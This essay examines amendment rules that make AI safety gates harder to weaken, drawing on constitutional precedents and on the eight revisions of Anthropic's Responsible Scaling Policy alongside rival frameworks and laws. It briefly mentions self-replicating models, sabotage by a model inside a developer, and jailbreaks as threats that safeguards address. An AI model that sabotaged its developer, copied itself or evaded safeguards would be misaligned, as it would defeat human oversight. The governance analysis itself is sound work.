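# Making AI safety rules harder to weaken than to strengthen

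## Safety gates, amendment rules and the ways to protect them

A safety gate is a check that an organisation must pass before it takes a risky step. The standard example in AI development is a test that a model must pass before its developer releases it. AI companies write such gates into their own policies, legislatures write them into statutes, and treaty drafters propose them for states. Every gate also has a less noticed amendment rule, which sets who must agree to any change in the gate. If the people whom a gate constrains can change it by an ordinary vote, they can remove it as soon as it gets in their way. One remedy is an amendment rule that makes the gate harder to weaken than to keep or tighten.

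A hypothetical AI company has a board of seven directors. Its charter requires an outside laboratory to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. The charter also lets the board change any rule by a simple majority of four votes. One week before a launch, the laboratory asks for another month, and a director moves to drop the test.

### Why the pressure comes when the gate binds

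For most of the year the testing rule places little burden on this company, and nobody proposes repealing it. The burden comes all at once, when the rule is about to stop a launch. By then the company has announced a date and a rival may release first, while the harm the test might have prevented is still uncertain. The directors who will have to answer for the delay also vote on whether to repeal the rule.

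Requiring only a simple majority to repeal the testing rule offers little protection at that moment. Suppose a launch also takes four votes. If four directors want to ship on time, the same four can repeal the rule. If only three want to, the launch fails anyway. Either way, the result is the same as having no testing rule. Someone still has to propose the repeal openly and under their own name, which may embarrass a hesitant director but won't stop a determined majority.

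The record of real AI companies supports part of this story. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues from incentives that rivals can undercut a laboratory by spending less on safety, so when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides something closer to a measurement. It traces individual commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions of safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the main document. Zhu counts 173 newly added commitments separately, and if they are included, those 230 changes make up a little under half of the total.

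These figures also do not show that weakenings cluster in the weeks before a launch. That claim still rests on reasoning about incentives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cautions that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves, and that some weakenings may correct badly calibrated commitments. Unless the company explains its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it is correcting a commitment or retreating from it. This ambiguity may matter most when a change is made close to a high-stakes deployment decision.

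### Raising the bar, in one direction or both

A weakening change, such as dropping the outside test, lets a risky step go ahead with less evidence, fewer safeguards or less oversight than before.

Perry observes in *Entrenching and Undercutting* that an institution has default rules for changing the law within its jurisdiction. An entrenching rule makes change harder than the default. Entrenchment can block strengthening changes as well as weakening ones. If the charter required six votes out of seven for any change to the testing rule, two directors could block the motion to drop the test, but they could also block a motion to add a second test. An asymmetric amendment rule requires more for a weakening change than for a strengthening one, such as six votes to drop the test and four to add another.

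Under the asymmetric version, four directors can adopt a requirement that six must later agree to remove, so a narrow majority can bind a larger one. New Zealand's parliament guards against a similar problem. *Does Content Count?* (Oakley, 2024) explains that its standing orders require a proposal to entrench a provision to win the same share of votes that the provision would then require for its own repeal. If a board copied this safeguard in full, tightening would become as hard as loosening, which would defeat part of the asymmetry's purpose.

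The idea of entrenching rules, or making them hard to change, comes from constitutional law. The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which John Locke wrote, declared themselves "sacred and unalterable", as *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* recounts. The United States Constitution can be amended, but two thirds of both houses of Congress (or a convention) must propose the amendment and three quarters of the states must ratify it. In addition, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Albert (2017), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, treats entrenchment as a matter of degree, from provisional to permanent. The British tradition resisted entrenchment. On the orthodox view of the jurist A. V. Dicey, which Oakley sets out, a sovereign parliament can make or unmake any law, so no parliament can bind its successors. Later lawyers have answered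 that a parliament may still change the procedure by which it makes law, and much of the case law on entrenchment grew out of that dispute. Most of these constitutional bars make change harder in both directions. Asymmetric entrenchment uses the same mechanisms but also requires a judgement about which direction is dangerous.

### The tools

Suppose that in a calm month the seven directors decide to protect the testing rule from their future selves. They have six tools, which they can combine.

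A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half. If dropping the test takes six votes of seven, any two directors who still want the test can keep it. The protection lasts only as long as two such directors are on the board and willing to vote no. In Hungary, changing the constitution required the votes of two thirds of parliament. *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* (Kovács and Tóth, 2011) records that in 2010 the party Fidesz and its satellite party won 68% of the seats with 53% of the votes. A contributor to the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog observes that from then on, the two parties could draft and amend the constitution without compromising with anyone. Similarly, if a company's largest shareholder picks six of the seven directors, those six have enough votes to drop the test without the seventh.

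Unanimity is the strictest form of supermajority and lets any one director block the change. It protects the test very strongly as long as one director remains convinced of its value, but it gives the same power to a director who is merely stubborn.

A veto holder is a person or body whose refusal alone blocks a change. A unanimity rule makes every director a veto holder, but one outside the organisation is more useful because an outsider has no launch date to meet. The charter could bar the company from dropping the test unless a regulator or an independent trustee agrees. An outsider who depends on the company for fees or information, however, may not be very independent.

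A legal ban on lowering protection, set by statute or treaty, lets whoever administers a rule tighten it but not relax it. A court or a higher authority strikes down any attempt to relax it. The Carolina approach, by contrast, froze the text against improvement too. The ban has to come from an authority above the board, because a ban the board adopts for itself is only as strong as the board's own amendment rule.

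A waiting period is a fixed delay between when a change is decided and when it takes effect. With a sixty-day delay, if the directors voted to drop the test a week before launch, the test would still apply to that launch, so most of their motive for the vote would disappear. A majority that planned ahead could still drop the test in time, but the delay would give other people time to notice and object. For the same reason, the OSCE, the European security organisation, advised Moldova that procedures for revising its constitution should allow enough time for institutional and public debate.

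The mildest tool is a duty to publish and justify changes. It doesn't block any change, but it exposes the developer to embarrassment and outside scrutiny. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer that materially modifies its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a changelog saying how and why the framework changed, and gives signatories five business days to send each update to the EU's AI Office. Under the Californian deadline, the invented board could drop the test on Monday, launch the following week and publish its justification afterwards.

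A duty to give reasons for a revision does not guarantee that anyone learns what changed. Zhu compared each revision with the developer's own account of it and found that 64% of material changes were silent, meaning that a reader of the account would not have learned which commitment had changed and in which direction. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). The overall figure falls to 30% if naming the general class of commitment counts as disclosure. In one revision, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling ("e.g. 2x") from a threshold about accelerating AI research, while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive and proposes requiring developers to list every material change with its direction. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because no human other than Zhu checked the coding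 and the line between partly and fully announced changes was hard to draw consistently.

Whichever tools the directors choose, their charter must also specify who decides whether a proposed change would weaken a safety rule, whether the amendment rule applies to changes to itself, and what happens when the protected rule is wrong.

### Who decides what counts as weakening

Suppose the charter now requires six votes for weakening changes and four for all others. The impatient director withdraws the motion to drop the test and proposes to replace it with a longer test that the company's own staff will run. The new test covers more dangers but removes the outsider. If the board decides by simple majority whether this is a weakening, four directors can declare that it isn't and then adopt it with the same four votes, bypassing the six-vote requirement without amending it. Every asymmetric amendment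 rule raises this classification question, because somebody has to decide which threshold applies.

In New Zealand, the Speaker of the House of Representatives decides whether a change to electoral law needs more than a simple majority. Six provisions of that law are "reserved", and changing them takes either 75% of the House or a majority in a referendum. In 1975 an amendment about the size of electorates won a simple majority, but the Speaker ruled that it had failed because it needed the higher one. RNZ's *Overwhelming vote meet reserved provision* reports that a later Speaker, Adrian Rurawhe, told the House in advance which clause of a bill on the Māori electoral roll affected a reserved provision and said he would put it to a separate vote. The Speaker's task is fairly easy because the law lists the reserved sections and the higher threshold applies to changes in either direction. An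 asymmetric rule is harder to apply because someone must also judge whether a change strengthens or weakens the protections.

Zhu's coding rules give some idea of how hard it is to tell whether a change weakens or strengthens a safety rule. They treat a change as material if it alters the scope of a commitment, its threshold, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses or what consequence follows. They count a change that moves in both directions as a weakening and flag it. (Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the weakening share from 75% to 70%.) Repeated runs of the coding agreed closely on direction, which suggests that written criteria and a default for mixed cases can settle much of the question before a dispute arises. This isn't evidence that seven directors would agree, because the coders were all language models applying one author's written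 rules, and they had no commercial stake in the result. Under Zhu's default, the proposal for a longer in-house test would count as a weakening and need six votes.

Workarounds never reach the classifier because they weaken a rule in effect without amending it, through reinterpretation, waiver, new categories or non-enforcement. For example, the board might call next week's release a "preview" and decide that a preview does not count as shipping, leaving the text of the charter unchanged.

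### Lowering the bar first

Now suppose that the charter requires six votes to drop the test but says nothing about how to change the six-vote requirement itself. The ordinary rule of four votes then applies to it. Four directors can remove the gate in two steps:

1. They amend the amendment rule, replacing "six votes" with "four votes". This takes four votes.
2. They drop the test under the amended rule. This also takes four votes.

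Both votes can happen in one meeting. The defence, self-protection, is to apply the higher bar to changes in the amendment rule itself, so that step one also needs six votes. Lawyers call a provision with this feature doubly entrenched and one without it singly entrenched.

This evasion succeeded in Hungary. In the mid-1990s, parliament added a constitutional clause, Article 24(5), that required four fifths of all members to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution. The clause contained no rule about its own repeal, and two thirds of parliament could generally amend the constitution. On 5 July 2010 the new majority repealed it by a two-thirds vote, and by the following April the country had a new constitution. In *Testimony*, given to a United States commission, Scheppele (2013) says that the new constitution passed with the votes of the Fidesz bloc alone and calls the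 four-fifths clause the only remaining barrier.

Andrew Arato, writing on the constitutional-law blog I-CONnect while the drafting was under way, argued that the repeal was invalid. If two thirds of parliament could delete a four-fifths rule, he reasoned, the rule would not bind, so the clause must implicitly require four fifths for its own repeal. One commenter, with the American constitution in mind, replied that two steps still offer more protection than one, because legislators have to attack the safeguard openly and the process takes longer. Arato answered that legislators can pass both steps together. He also conceded that the parliament of the 1990s had meant the clause to expire but had mistakenly left the expiry date out of the constitutional text. His argument seems right about the purpose of such clauses, but Hungary's Constitutional Court had already declared itself unable to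 review constitutional amendments, and the repeal stood.

The same evasion failed in New South Wales. The *Constitution (Legislative Council) Amendment Act, 1929* prohibited abolishing the upper house, the Legislative Council, unless voters approved the bill in a ballot held at least two months after both houses had passed it. Subsection 6 applied the same requirement to any bill repealing the section that imposed it. Late in 1930 a new government got two bills through both houses, one repealing the section and the other abolishing the Council, and put neither to the voters. Members of the Council sued, and the case reached the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from Australia. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), the court held that neither bill could lawfully be presented for royal assent until the voters had approved it.

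Subsection 6 was necessary to that result but not sufficient. An imperial statute of 1865 required colonial legislatures to pass laws about their own constitution in whatever "manner and form" the law in force prescribed, and the Privy Council rested its decision on that statute. Without a superior law and a court willing to apply it, a majority can ignore a self-protecting clause. A company's directors can do the same unless someone outside the board can enforce the charter.

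New Zealand sits between the two cases. Oakley reports that its lawmakers deliberately left their entrenching section singly entrenched in 1956, so that no court would have to rule on the matter if a later parliament overturned it. Many lawyers now think that single entrenchment works as well as double. They can cite Lord Nicholls, who reasoned in a British case about a different kind of procedure that an express prohibition also forbids "achieving the same result by two steps rather than one". New Zealand's Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 2018. In a transcript from the Courts of New Zealand, counsel argued more modestly that even a singly entrenched rule forces parliament to confront openly what it is doing. Although Arato believes the self-reference can be implied, he advises drafters to write it in, which the invented board could do with one clause.

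### When the protected rule is wrong

The bar for weakening a rule protects bad rules as well as good ones, because it depends only on how many directors agree. Suppose researchers show that the outside test misses the dangers that matter, or the only laboratory qualified to run it closes, and the directors want to replace it with a better test. If two directors disagree, or if the classifier treats any departure from the old test as a weakening, the charter holds the company to a check that no longer protects anyone. People who can't amend a bad rule also have a good reason to work around it, and they may keep working around rules after the bad one is gone.

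National constitutions have this problem too. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes proposals to amend the United States Constitution as "dead on arrival" whatever their merits, because of the majorities they need. How much a threshold obstructs change depends partly on voting arithmetic. Some entrenchment is also open to objection on principle. In November 2022 New Zealand's Green Party won a vote to entrench a ban on privatising water services at a 60% threshold, but parliament reversed the clause within weeks after heavy criticism. Oakley takes the episode to show that entrenchment in New Zealand should be reserved for the basic rules of democracy, and that a governing majority should not use it to lock in contested policy. A safety test could fall on either side of that line. Its defenders will say that it guards against harm no later vote can undo, and its critics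 will say that it locks in one board's technical opinion.

Some designers address this problem by adding a failsafe, a deliberate route for changing a protected rule without the consent of its usual guardian. New Zealand's referendum option can serve as one, because voters can approve a change that a minority in parliament would have blocked. The invented charter might let an independent arbitrator release the board from the test on proof that the test no longer works. People who want to remove a good rule can also use a failsafe, so the same three questions apply to it, beginning with who judges the proof. Sometimes the threshold for changing a rule is itself the mistake. When Bulgaria considered making its constitution easier to amend, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, did not object in principle, according to BTA's *Venice Commission on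 Bulgaria's Draft New Constitution*, but it asked for a convincing explanation and a very thorough public debate first.

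## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a safety policy the company can revise itself

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. For its first two and a half years it worked much like the invented company's testing rule, but with several gates, called capability thresholds. Each threshold named a capability that would make a model dangerous, and Anthropic set out the safeguards it would need before it trained or released a model beyond that threshold. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, required defences against novices seeking chemical or biological weapons and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who holds them run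 the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

### The amendment rule

The rule for changing the policy has stayed almost the same since 2023. The first version required the board to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Version 2.0, in October 2024, had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, propose changes for the board to decide on. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept this arrangement. The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still requires changes to be "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". The board must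 consult the Trust, but the Trust cannot veto a change. The same procedure applies whether a change tightens or loosens the policy. It also applies to the amendment rule itself, so the board could weaken that rule by an ordinary decision.

Outsiders now get slightly less notice of changes to the policy. In the 2024 text, Anthropic promised to update the public version before any change took effect. Version 3.4 lets it publish a change "prior to or on its effective date", so a weaker rule can take effect on the day it is published.

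The Trust has gained power elsewhere in the policy. Version 3.2 let it request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are regular public assessments of the danger the company's models pose. It also required the Trust's approval of the reviewers and entitled it to regular briefings. The Trust has a veto when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risks its rivals already create, because both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. But the board can amend the clause that creates this veto after mere consultation. If the Trust refused to approve a report, the board could in principle delete the requirement and then approve the report alone, the same two-step evasion that succeeded in Hungary. The Trust's power over board seats may deter the board from doing this.

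Three passages of Version 3.4 treat loosening as worse than tightening, though none sets a higher bar for it. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or replace them with measures that are "equally or more robust". When it changes a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it should make "a strong attempt" not to raise the risk significantly. It also "will strive to avoid" making the goals of its published safety roadmap less ambitious merely because it cannot reach them. That last promise distinguishes corrections from retreats roughly as a critic would want, but Anthropic itself decides which kind of change it is making.

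### Eight revisions

The table sorts the main changes in each revision by direction.

| Version and date in force | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three; fixed testing methods dropped; ability to self-replicate no longer triggers safeguards | New threshold for AI research ability; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Deadline for defining the next level's tests dropped | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
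| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | More insiders left out of the ASL-3 security standard | None |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Unilateral pledge not to proceed without adequate safeguards dropped | Risk Reports, a safety roadmap, some external review |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Narrower reading of the AI research threshold | None of substance |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | None | New powers for the Trust over external review |
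| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Arguably the new biological and chemical threshold | Arguably the same threshold |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed again; fewer staff see full Risk Reports | Public notice of every redaction |

Version 2.0 relaxed several testing rules that Anthropic had found hard to keep. It lengthened the three-month interval between tests because, Anthropic said, that schedule pushed teams to put frequent tests ahead of better ones. Anthropic (2026) also records on its policy page that its latest round of testing had finished three days late, and that one set of tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin in the old policy. Version 2.0 also dropped that margin, because nobody could yet predict it with confidence. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later, but the lapses it admitted seem too small to suggest that the old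 rules would have held that model back.

The change to the self-replication threshold went further. The 2023 text required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. From October 2024, that ability led only to more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had come to believe ASL-3 was unnecessary at that level. Version 2.0 also added a threshold and new reporting duties, so the revision as a whole is mixed and would count as a weakening under Zhu's default for mixed changes.

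In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This may be a sensible way to organise the work, but it also removed a deadline shortly before it fell due. Seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, which under the old commitment would have required finished tests for ASL-4.

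Version 2.2 changed one footnote, eight days before the launch of Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic was about to apply the ASL-3 security standard for the first time. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, meaning skilled employees under a foreign state's control. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", which includes employees with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that novices are more likely to get help with weapons by tricking a guarded model than by using a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal a model. For models that can do AI research, it said the danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

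Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized the change the day after the launch. He wrote that the public could not tell how many employees had the relevant access, and that on a natural reading it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in through a hacked employee's access, so a standard that leaves employees out may also protect less against outside attackers. ASL-3 also has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold, and by then a stolen copy could greatly speed up a careless rival's research. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had not been meeting the old standard when it lowered the requirements, although he allowed that temporary measures might have kept the company compliant. He did not think the immediate danger from Opus 4 was large.

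Everyone agrees that this revision weakened the standard, but they disagree about how much and about why Anthropic made it when it did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to invent such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its own, describes some of the background in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some people had believed that the standard aimed to stop even technical staff with authorised access from stealing weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had assumed a lower bar, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without some of its more burdensome controls. By his account, the footnote cleared up an old confusion, which makes bad faith less likely but doesn't explain why Anthropic settled the question in the week before the standard first applied.

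### Version 3.0 and the pause

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, in which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause unilaterally. It separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

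The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. If the race is close and rivals are careless, the current policy states only that Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause.

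Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic removed this gate under pressure from a security requirement it might have to meet within two years, rather than from an imminent launch. Two weeks earlier, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but admitted that this was becoming hard to show. According to Karnofsky, the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching higher thresholds within two years. People generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed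 thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Critics and supporters mostly agree on what the rewrite removed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and that this will make later coordination between laboratories and governments harder. The research organisation GovAI is less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, and it values the new reports and roadmap, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments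 without adding anything in return.

### A threshold redefined twice

The most important edits since February 2026 have been to the threshold for automated AI research. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, a heavily redacted Risk Report needs outside review, and the duties to delay can apply. In Version 3.0, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI had doubled the rate at which capabilities improve or that it had doubled researchers' productivity.

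Version 3.1 adopted the first meaning, which is harder to satisfy because doubling the research work need not double the progress. Anthropic said on its policy page that this did not significantly change the substance. It again called the revision mostly a clarification in the policy's changelog, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. An amendment rule with a higher bar for weakening would have required somebody to choose between those descriptions, but under the existing rule the choice had no effect.

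In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress dried up and the overall rate stayed flat. It explained that it wanted to detect the onset of runaway self-improvement, and that a flat trend might stay flat. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

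That revision took effect on 8 July, and the next Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the report with access to unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks were low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the factor of 2 in the definition. With a margin this small, the exact wording of the definition can determine whether a model counts as having crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

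Zinner reports that Anthropic told the American securities regulator on 10 November that it had met the threshold, even under the narrower wording. Zinner's article credits a bot as co-author but quotes the document directly. Anthropic based its claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its newest released model, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. It said it was still "evaluating the implications". Version 2.2 had also listed a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress among its highest thresholds. Anthropic had therefore dropped its pledge to hold back less than nine months before announcing that it had reached a point much like the one the pledge was written for.

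Version 3.3 is harder to classify. In 2025 the upper threshold for weapons covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. It now covers models that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Replacing an expert is a more demanding test than providing substantial help, but a team with millions of dollars has fewer resources than a state, so the two changes have opposing effects on the threshold. Anthropic said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". It published the system card for its Mythos 5 model two weeks later.

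Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must see the complete Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The remaining staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some contents and the company's growth. Employees are among the few people who could notice a bad risk assessment before publication, so the change probably weakened oversight, even if the security concern is real.

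### Whether to bind the company in advance

Karnofsky took "significant responsibility" for Version 3.0, and he defends the ability to revise the policy as well as the text itself. He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable will try to satisfy its letter and neglect its purpose, and a burdensome requirement with little benefit may turn people against safety policies in general. The less confident a company is that it can write a good commitment, the more weight he thinks these dangers deserve. He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but objects to making every change hard.

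He also denies that the policy needed to be unbreakable. He and METR hoped it would push companies to develop safeguards, give regulators something tested to copy and build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never a core goal. He credits the policy with much of Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), because a public goal made many departments work on one problem. He is less sure that the policy helped security. The ASL-3 standard concentrated effort on a few measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, and he worries that more ordinary defences suffered.

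The record of revisions supports part of this. The three-month testing interval led to rushed tests, the sixfold margin required a prediction that nobody could make, and Anthropic has needed three attempts to define one threshold. If changing the 2023 text had required a supermajority, the company might have spent years complying with rules that it no longer defended. Version 2.2 fits this pattern less well, because Anthropic's explanation for leaving out more insiders doesn't cite any discovery made in May 2025. Its reasons concern how weapons help would spread and how many employees could steal a model, and it could have given most of them when it wrote the standard in 2024.

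A reply to Greenblatt's post argued that late changes can be justified. A company that does not understand a risk well in advance may understand it much better as the decision approaches, and an unbiased company could then rationally conclude that a lower bar is enough. A biased company would also lower the bar, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. The reply concluded that voluntary policies give less assurance than people suppose, and that they are mainly useful for showing how a company currently thinks.

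The reply in the same discussion was that people need time to criticise a policy before it applies. The proposed norm was therefore that people should, by default, regard substantially weakening a policy just as it comes into use as "somewhat bad", and as worse if the company does not explain the change well. The defender of late changes found this fairly persuasive and suggested that companies specify a period for public comment before a change takes effect, which would amount to a waiting period.

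A rule requiring 30 days' notice of any weakening would have affected some revisions much more than others, if the notice had started on the dates they actually took effect. Version 2.2 would have begun on 13 June 2025, so Opus 4 would have had to meet the older security standard or launch about three weeks late. The older definition of automated research would have governed the assessment of 15 July 2026. Version 3.0 would have started in late March instead of late February, with little visible harm, since Karnofsky had been pressing for such a change for about a year. The longer testing interval would have arrived a month later. The rule would have interfered mostly with the revisions whose timing looks suspicious and left Anthropic free to correct all its mistakes, but it would not have saved the pledge to pause.

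Saving that pledge would have required a veto or a supermajority rule, and Karnofsky has a stronger reply to that idea. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design at the start if he had expected people to treat every loosening as dishonourable. Drafters who know they can't easily retreat will promise less. An amendment rule that guards against weakening may therefore end up protecting a weaker policy, and nobody can observe the stronger one the drafters would otherwise have written. But if drafters can withdraw a strong promise, people will believe it only until the first withdrawal. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, and concludes that the policy now rests on trust.

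Both camps can cite Anthropic's conduct late in 2026. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he thinks developers now need to slow down. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. No incident prompted the delay, according to Amodei. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help develop its successors, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). So a developer can restrain itself without a binding pledge, as Karnofsky would expect. But it can also end such a delay whenever it likes, and six weeks is far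 less than the years he thought the old policy might require.

### When a rival lowers its safeguards

A company can also write into its policy when it may loosen its own rules. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested an escape clause for a developer that found the risks from others' progress unacceptably high and had tried every other way to prevent them, including lobbying intensely for regulation. In some scenarios, the developer might then continue, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause before Version 3.0. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

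OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that Google's own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It sets no limit on how far Google's safeguards can fall and no procedure for invoking the exception.

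These clauses bypass the amendment rule, because the company can lower its safeguards without changing the text. Even a charter that required unanimity for every weakening would not stop a board from using an exception already in the charter. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage by requiring it to stay more protective than its rival, though one careless developer could still lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and comparing safeguards requires information that rivals seldom publish in full.

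Before 2026, Anthropic's policy applied the strict rule unless a rival's conduct justified an exception. Under the present policy, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are demonstrably careful. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. Uncertainty about rivals, which used to keep the strict rule in force, now tends to leave Anthropic free to proceed.

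### What the law requires when a framework changes

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that breaks its framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publicly justify the change, but the justification need not persuade anyone, and no official has to approve the change. A company that expects to miss its own standard therefore has a legal reason to lower it first, the sequence Greenblatt suspected in 2025.

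New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and a large developer that makes a material change to its framework will likewise have to publish the new version with a justification. Both laws impose this duty whether the change strengthens or weakens the developer's safeguards.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, involves a regulator sooner. Signatories must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of any update to their frameworks within five business days of confirming it. If the code had existed in May 2025 and Anthropic had confirmed Version 2.2 on the day it took effect, the deadline would have been 21 May, the day before Opus 4 launched. Signatories must also keep their frameworks at least at the state of the art, which could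 give the AI Office grounds to object to a serious weakening. This is the closest any of the three comes to treating weakening differently from strengthening. But the code doesn't set stricter procedures for loosening a framework, and signatories don't need the AI Office's consent to change one.

A company can also choose which document the law governs. Anthropic explains in Version 3.4 that it handles the requirements of statutes such as SB 53, which define catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, in "separate compliance frameworks". The duty to justify changes applies to the framework a developer publishes under the statute, so revising the better-known policy may not trigger it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complains that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker framework for legal compliance alongside its main policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*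 reproduces the complaint, including Calvin's claim that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on models a company uses internally. Amodei has disputed parts of Calvin's wider list of criticisms. Whoever is right, Anthropic can keep its legal promises modest and put more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy that it can revise under its own amendment rule.

Amodei now proposes legislation that would take some of these decisions away from companies. As Mathur describes it, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they found the risk unacceptable. A developer could then rewrite its own policy without removing the regulator's power to block either one.

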